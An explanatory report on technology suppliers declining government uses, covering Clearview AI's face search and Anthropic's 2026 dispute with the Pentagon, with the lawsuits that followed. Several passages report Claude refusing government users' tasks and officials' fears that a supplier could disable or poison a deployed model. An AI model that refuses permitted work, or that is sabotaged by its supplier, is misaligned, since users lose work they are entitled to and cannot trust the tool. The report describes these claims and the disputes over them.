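Hill told Harvard that Clearview had "made an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one". Before Clearview, its main founder, Hoan Ton-That, made Facebook apps, iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that he hired one engineer to write the program that collected pictures and another to develop the matching algorithm from academic papers. He could also build on free open-source software.

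The pictures were free too, although collecting them often broke websites' rules. By early 2020 Clearview had about three billion images, some of them copied from the sites of companies that had withheld face search. Google and Facebook were among the companies that demanded at that time that Clearview stop copying images from their sites.

Clearview found customers by giving police free trials. A detective in Gainesville, Florida, told Hill that he had a stack of unsolved cases with photographs from cash machines and bank counters. The state's system had found no matches, but Clearview found one after another. Until then, police systems had mostly searched mugshots and driving-licence photographs. Clearview could also see whom the police were searching for. When officers ran Hill's photograph for her, the company received an alert and told them not to talk to her.

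The database grew to about 30 billion images by 2023 and to more than 60 billion by March 2026, according to Harvard and to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). The number of people pictured is much smaller.

Clearview at first sold to private businesses as well as governments. According to The Verge Today, thousands of companies, including Walmart and Bank of America, had used it before it announced in May 2020 that it would stop selling to private businesses. The US Air Force had signed a $50,000 contract with Clearview in December 2019.

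The company still had little money relative to its influence. A retired judge who mediated a lawsuit against it said it could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". Using its confidential accounts, the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that it was worth about $225 million in January 2024.

### The sales bans of June 2020

Three much larger companies limited their sales to police in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition face-matching service for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed the technology.

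None of them had been selling police a search of the open internet. Rekognition, for example, compared a face with a collection that the customer supplied, such as a county's mugshots. Police had plenty of other suppliers for that, including Japan's NEC, France's Idemia and the American company Rank One Computing. The search that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams in January 2020 used algorithms from NEC and Rank One. Police at Nashville's airport started using Clearview in May 2020, a month before the announcements, according to Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*.

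Amazon and Microsoft appear to have kept their bans. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms of its service for OpenAI's models. But Microsoft did not mention federal agencies in its promise, and IBM's promise did not stop it from taking a £54.7 million contract in 2023 for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. Congress has still not passed the national law that Microsoft asked for.

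It is hard to find any police force that had to give up face recognition because of these bans. They may have had more effect on politics, because three of the world's best-known technology companies had agreed, at least for now, that the police should not have their product without new rules. That made it easier for city councils to say the same.

### What immigration agents use

An investigator at the Department of Homeland Security used Clearview's app to identify a man in a child-abuse photograph. The search found him in the background of someone else's Instagram picture. The department subscribed to Clearview afterward and has remained a customer.

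The Department of Homeland Security has broadened its use of Clearview. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the department that arrests and deports people, gave Clearview a contract worth up to $9.2 million over as many as four years. Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract* describes Clearview as a central tool for identifying suspects beyond child-protection cases. ICE did not seek competing bids, saying that only Clearview could meet its needs.

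Customs and Border Protection (CBP) followed in February 2026 with a one-year contract for 15 Clearview AI licences, according to FedScoop. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* gives the price as $225,000, or $15,000 a licence. That is small beside the $315 million CBP has for fiscal year 2026 to identify suspicious people and shipments. Congress approves this money in broad terms without voting on the particular tools, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. Congress could forbid the purchase, as it cut off Total Information Awareness, but it would first have to notice such a small item.

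Clearview is also moving into other work. The Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted six accounts for missing-person cases, Kimery reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026). Besides matching faces, a Clearview prototype could automatically research a person's background and associates, according to Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (2026).

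On the street, agents mostly rely instead on Mobile Fortify, a phone app that checks a person's face or fingerprints against the government's own records. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) describes it as border technology that ICE has used on people inside the country. According to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), the app's databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. The Department of Homeland Security's published list of its AI systems names NEC as the vendor.

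ICE also wants local police to have a version of its facial recognition app. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that more than a thousand agencies could get an app that verifies immigration status. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reports that some local police already had access by June 2026.

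No technology company could have prevented this by withholding its photographs. People have to give the government their pictures to get a passport or visa, so the state needed only face-matching software, which many companies sell.

### Why one willing company was enough

Hill describes Clearview's advantage as "ethical arbitrage". The largest companies had declined to sell a valuable product, and the research needed to copy it was public. Their restraint helped create a new supplier, because Clearview would have found it much harder to attract money or customers if Google had already been selling the same thing.

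If face search is so cheap to copy, Clearview should have many competitors, yet ICE claimed that Clearview had none. That claim may be overstated, since agencies often describe a preferred supplier as unique. A website called PimEyes also sells face searches to anyone for about $30 a month, which suggests that the engineering is manageable. The law is more likely to be keeping other companies out.

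The Illinois act allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. A million people with one claim each could demand between $1 billion and $5 billion. That is a serious threat to Google, but it may deter a poorer company like Clearview much less, because Clearview could go bankrupt long before it had paid most of the claimants.

Clearview could not afford a large payment to settle the class action against it, so it offered the people in its database the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the 2024 valuation. Two objectors complained that the victims would profit from the growth of the business they were suing. In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the settlement because nobody had separately represented people outside the four states it favoured. The court did not object to the stake, or to the lack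 of any order for Clearview to stop collecting faces.

### Where the law did restrict it

An earlier settlement, with the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022, had more practical effect. It permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois act. Clearview also agreed not to serve Illinois police for five years. Hamilton notes that Clearview has since let people in other states opt out, or stopped doing business there, when new privacy laws required it.

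Clearview withdrew from Canada in July 2020 while privacy regulators there were investigating it, and they later found that it had broken the law. Sweden's regulator instead fined the country's police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the app, and a police force cannot ignore its national regulator as easily as a company in New York can.

Fining Clearview itself has worked badly. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because the company had not complied. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, concludes that Europe's enforcement of its privacy law against Clearview is not going well. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. The ban has no exception for police, but the act does not cover systems used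 only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Britain's case against Clearview is about whether a company can escape privacy law by working for foreign governments. The UK privacy regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no power to do either. A higher tribunal reversed most of that decision in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). According to Ashfords, the judges reasoned by comparison with a security camera, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording, whether or not anyone watches the footage.

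Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it over three days in October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the charity Privacy International argued against the company that only governments themselves can claim the protection Clearview wants. More than four years after the fine, the courts were still considering whether the regulator could impose it. Clearview is more worried about the deletion order than the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that such an order could end its business. This is presumably because Clearview cannot reliably tell which of its billions of faces are British.

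## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

Clearview copied face search with only a couple of hired engineers, but very few companies can train a frontier model. At the start of 2026, the Pentagon depended on one of them, Anthropic, for its classified work. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon broke with the company over these two limits in February and was still replacing it in September.

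Anthropic's lawsuit put many of the two sides' emails on the public record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts and relies largely on evidence that neither side disputed.

### What Anthropic allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for government customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for these customers was looser than its public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

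The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic also could not alter a model or switch it off once the military had installed it. It could only train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before accepting. If a military unit had used Claude to sort through Americans' location records without telling Anthropic, the company would probably have learned of it from press reports.

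The Pentagon accepted these terms for more than a year. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes defence officials who called Claude "far and away the best" model.

The Pentagon's position changed after Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over its AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He set out to renegotiate with every supplier. That autumn Anthropic was discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon told the company it would have to drop all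 its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

### The memorandum of 9 January

The Department of War (2026) made this demand general policy in a strategy memorandum signed by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

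The memorandum's best-known sentence is "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, and in that sense he seemed to be accepting models that might misbehave. But the surrounding paragraph is about how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI, so he may have been thinking partly of agreement among its own offices. Either way, he wanted less caution. A few lines later he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

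Two lesser-known instructions also affected the dispute. Hegseth wanted suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a main criterion for future purchases. A supplier could therefore cause the Pentagon real trouble by withholding its next model, even if it had no control over the current one.

He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Many limits on military AI are in the Pentagon's own policies, which it can waive or rewrite. An "any lawful use" clause does not protect a supplier against that.

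### Reliability, law and who decides

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February, its chief executive called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and said he would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

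Amodei argued that mass surveillance with AI was legal, where it was legal at all, only because the law had not caught up. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently no agency had enough analysts to piece together the records of a whole population. A capable model could do that automatically. Better models would therefore strengthen his case against surveillance, though they would weaken his case against autonomous weapons.

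The Pentagon held that an elected government, not a supplier, decides how its armed forces may lawfully use a tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael made a more practical complaint, telling Pirate Wires that he could not predict every exception that an organisation of three million people would need.

In early December, Michael had asked Anthropic about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Claude might help stop. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. By Michael's account, the military would have 90 seconds to act, and Anthropic told him to call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic called this "patently false". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical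 nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) also reports that the two sides gave starkly different accounts.

Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Michael also weakened his own example by telling Pirate Wires that Anthropic had granted an exception for using lasers against a swarm of drones and had been open to automation in missile defence.

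His general point is still strong. An army cannot negotiate over terms of service during an attack, and even people who like Anthropic's two limits might not want every supplier to set its own. Amodei answered that the Pentagon could use another supplier, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch. That answer would be enough in most markets, but it was less convincing in early 2026, when the Pentagon had no other frontier model ready for its classified systems.

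### The break

The talks deteriorated in January. The Next Web (2026) quotes emails in which Michael called Anthropic's limits "just not workable" and offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei replied that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not address his concern.

A January raid in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The forces used Palantir software that included Claude. Michael says that an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir how the military had used Claude, and implied that the company might cut off the software if it disapproved. Anthropic denied this. Before the break, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in the raid.

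On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree to all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not agree, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential. A defence official told Axios that the talks were continuing because "we need them and we need them now".

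On Wednesday night, the Pentagon sent what officials described as its best and final offer, according to a CBS News report cited by Common Dreams. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei wrote in a statement published on Thursday that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

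President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. When the United States attacked Iran the next day, Claude was still running inside Maven.

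Even then the two sides kept negotiating. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of its designation the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported on 5 March that a settlement was possible, but Anthropic filed its lawsuits four days later.

### Did the Pentagon want what Anthropic declined?

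On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the military wanted either of the things Anthropic had excluded. He said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in developing "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando, 2026).

If that were the full explanation, the Pentagon could have accepted the two exclusions without giving anything up. *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), a post on the law professor's blog Dorf on Law, argues that mass surveillance is unlawful and that using autonomous weapons under current conditions would probably violate international law. A contract for "any lawful purpose" therefore arguably excludes both already, so it is unclear why the Pentagon fought so hard against stating the exclusions.

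The Pentagon may have objected on principle, though the post's title suggests a more suspicious motive. If it let one company write exclusions into a contract, others would ask for their own, and a company could later argue that a borderline operation broke the terms. The Pentagon could therefore have rejected the exclusions without wanting to do anything they prohibited.

Michael's own remarks suggest that the Pentagon wanted to be free to collect public data in bulk. In a podcast interview quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, he complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people". He told Pirate Wires that it was "nuts" for AI companies to buy databases and copy the internet on a massive scale while denying the Pentagon the same freedom. He also said that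 spying on Americans was not the military's business. But bulk analysis of purchased data was what Amodei meant by mass surveillance. Parnell could truthfully deny any interest in illegal surveillance while the Pentagon kept its options open on legal surveillance.

Parnell's phrase about weapons was similarly narrow, because a person who switches on a weapon and sends it to search an area is involved even if the weapon then chooses its own targets. Michael told the same podcast that he needed a partner who would "work with me on autonomous", according to Finviz. He gave the example of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with interceptors in orbit, which would leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Anthropic might have accepted an exception for that, but Michael had told Amodei in January that the military made no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

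The evidence suggests that the Pentagon wanted to be free to automate weapons, and to analyse Americans' data within the law, without asking a supplier first. It does not show that anyone planned to put Claude in charge of a weapon, and large language models are slow and expensive compared with the software that guides an interceptor. What the Pentagon gave Anthropic's rival indicates how much it cared about each freedom.

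### OpenAI's terms

On 27 February, the day of the break, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The first two are essentially the same as Anthropic's. But the contract also lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", so the strength of the limits depends on the wording.

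The limit on weapons is weak because it bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says that later changes to laws and policies would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to them as they stood when OpenAI signed. The published extract supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by the date of the January 2023 version, but the sentence about human control has no date.

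The original limit on surveillance was not much stronger. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information without defining "unconstrained". On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment to the contract, which now rules out intentional surveillance of Americans, including by buying or using commercially available personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

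The amendment covers the practice Amodei had used as his main example. Coinlive reports that he told staff the Pentagon had asked Anthropic, near the end of their talks, to delete a clause about the bulk acquisition and analysis of data. If that is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had denied Anthropic within three days of the break, and was evidently willing to accept a written limit on purchased data. This makes it less likely that the Pentagon broke with Anthropic mainly to keep the ability to acquire and analyze such data, and more likely that it objected to who was setting the limit and how publicly.

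Still, the amendment covers only intentional surveillance. A search for foreign suspects that also collected Americans' records might not violate it. Amodei had warned the Pentagon in writing that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI's best argument is about enforcement. Its models run in the cloud, with safety filters that the company controls and can update, and its own security-cleared engineers work alongside the military. Anthropic could not operate such filters once the military had installed Claude Gov. OpenAI therefore claims that its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract does not allow.

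Running the model only in the cloud prevents it from controlling a weapon that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected weapon. The filters are useful only if OpenAI is willing to block the Pentagon, which has just punished Anthropic for setting limits. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". That seems too harsh, since a company that can see misuse has a better chance of stopping it. But Anthropic's limits were broader and did not depend on the Pentagon's own policy.

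Anthropic's stand probably helped produce the amendment. OpenAI was facing heavy public criticism for signing on the day Anthropic lost its contracts, and the new wording addressed the point Amodei had made most clearly. The Trump administration later banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens in a memorandum of 6 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban doesn't address Amodei's main complaint, which was about lawful surveillance.

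### Moving off Claude

The Pentagon signed a deal for a replacement within hours, but needed much longer to start using it. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and how exposed they would be if they lost access. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

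They nearly met it. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that he also said Maven and Palantir's other military systems had switched "months ago". The Pentagon therefore replaced Claude in its best-known targeting system in about six months or less, during a war. Meanwhile, Google agreed in April to classified use of its Gemini models, and by the end of August staff could use OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform.

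Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". He had ordered the change, so he had reason to praise the results. One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was enthusiastic about the new tools and now rejects work that staff have not run through AI at least once.

Another official was less impressed. This person pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. But the official mostly blamed the systems, which do not let users build agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) or connect the models to their email. Claude would presumably be less useful under the same restrictions. No published test compares the models on the same military tasks, so it is hard to say whether the Pentagon ended up with worse ones.

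The government was still interested in Anthropic's best work. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding weaknesses in software, and offered it to selected users for cyber-defence. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. News reports cited by the district court indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos. The government could do without Claude for analysing intelligence and planning operations, because several companies' models are good enough for that work, but it was less willing to give up a capability in which Anthropic was ahead.

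The dispute also changed how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael now says that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administration's June 2026 policy calls for bringing in several rival suppliers quickly, so that the government doesn't depend on any one of them. It also requires that no company be able to disable or substantially change a system in use without the government's approval. These changes will probably make the next company that declines easier to replace than Anthropic was.

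### What each company lost and gained

Civilian agencies dropped Anthropic much faster than the Pentagon did. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and several others had stopped using Claude or begun to phase it out. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it.

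Anthropic told the court that if the measures stayed in force, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It estimated that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

The break also won Anthropic admirers. Claude went to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend, and some ChatGPT users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. About 420,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in $100 million a year, the most Anthropic could have earned annually from its Pentagon agreement. Michael suspected that Anthropic had planned this, and accused it of leaking the negotiations to win over consumers who dislike Trump and to recruit OpenAI's researchers. The dispute was good publicity, but the surge in downloads doesn't show that Anthropic started it for that reason. The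 company was also risking far more revenue than it could expect to gain from new subscribers.

OpenAI lost some goodwill by taking the classified work, including among its own staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics team, resigned in March over the agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI said the government should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

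Anthropic's later accounts do not show the losses it feared. Wheatley reports that its revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The government had used similar growth in the spring to argue that the designation had done the company no real harm. The judge gave this argument little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March, before most of the growth took place. A second designation, under a different law, stayed in force, and an appeals court upheld it in September. Anthropic therefore grew quickly while shut out of much of the Pentagon's business, but Hegseth's ban on dealing with military contractors did not last long enough to show how many of its other customers would have left.

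## What a government can do to a company that declines

Anthropic's lawsuits tested most of the powers that the US government has over an unwilling supplier. The mildest is to buy from someone else. The government can also exclude the company from official work, discourage its other customers from doing business with it, or force it to supply the product. Over ten days in February and March 2026, the Trump administration used the first three powers against Anthropic and threatened to use the fourth.

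### Buying from someone else

No company has a right to the government's business. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, much like a private buyer, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. Anthropic did not dispute this. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures against the company in March but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers.

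Dropping a company can still be unlawful, depending on the government's reason. Lin ruled in August that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, broke the law when they dropped Claude, because they were carrying out a presidential order meant to punish Anthropic for its speech. Before ruling, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not say yes or no.

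A government can also set the same terms for every supplier, as Hegseth did in January with his "any lawful use" clause. In June 2026, President Trump added National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which requires that companies be unable to disable or substantially change an AI system in use without the government's approval. Anthropic already met that condition on military systems, because it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. OpenAI may find it harder to meet, because its safety filters run in the cloud, where it can update them. If officials count a stricter filter as a substantial change, OpenAI will need the Pentagon's permission to tighten its safeguards against military misuse.

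NSPM-11 also contains the administration's ban on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of US citizens. A president can replace a memorandum at any time, but the government would normally need the supplier's agreement to remove a limit from an existing contract.

General rules like these burden a company less than a designation does, because the company can read them before it bids and can choose not to bid without being labeled a danger to the country.

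### Two supply-chain laws

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws at once. Congress wrote both to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but worded them differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
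| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who can use the law | The Pentagon | Federal agencies generally |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to hear such cases |
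| Result | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Under either law, the official in charge must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with a company.

### The California ruling

Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a military system. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and defended them in contract talks. The Pentagon argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage, but Lin found nothing to support inferring that from open disagreement. She thought the government's reading would let the Pentagon treat any stubborn supplier as an adversary.

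The Pentagon's account of the danger also changed. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. The government's lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

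Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed none in his letters. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin found that the real motive was retaliation. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance". The two limits had been in force for about two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded them as a security risk in that time.

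Lin also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before the ban. She relied on a decision from earlier in August, in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before labelling it a Chinese military company. Lin saw no principled difference between that label and Anthropic's.

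### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start, declining in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. In its order, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

The hearing in May went better for Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes a remark from the bench: "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness". According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", but the other two judges decided that § 4713 did not require malice.

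Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He started from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to do certain things. Katsas wrote that this training had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual limits covered a military operation abroad. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would do what it needed.

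Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" in the statute to cover shaping a product so that it denies the user a function, whatever the motive. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic argued that it could not switch off an installed model. The majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would shape through training. It also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break, because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and expensive.

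The two courts drew very different conclusions from similar incidents. Lin described one from 2025, when Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The operation abroad was the raid that captured Maduro, which Anthropic had already said it did not object to. Lin considered these incidents misunderstandings that the two sides had resolved, while the majority saw them as evidence that such incidents could happen again.

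The majority has a point that a model trained to follow broad values may unexpectedly refuse a task nobody thought to test, possibly in the middle of a battle. But that is true of every frontier model that refuses some requests. OpenAI's filters fit the majority's definition at least as well as Claude's training does, because OpenAI can change them while the Pentagon is using its models. On this reading, the law gives officials a possible ground for excluding nearly any frontier developer. The main protections left are the findings on necessity and less intrusive measures, which this court reviewed deferentially.

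The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon's need to act quickly justified hearing from the company only after excluding it. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth declined to reconsider on 3 June. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, rather than for its views on regulating AI.

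### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. She wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being officially labeled a security threat.

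The text supports a reasonable answer to her. Congress already had the narrower wording of § 3252 when it passed the 2018 law, but it used "any person" instead of "adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". But the majority's reading could also cover a software company that stops maintaining an old program, because that denies its customers a function, and few people would call that a supply-chain attack.

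*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while what Congress said about the law points to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

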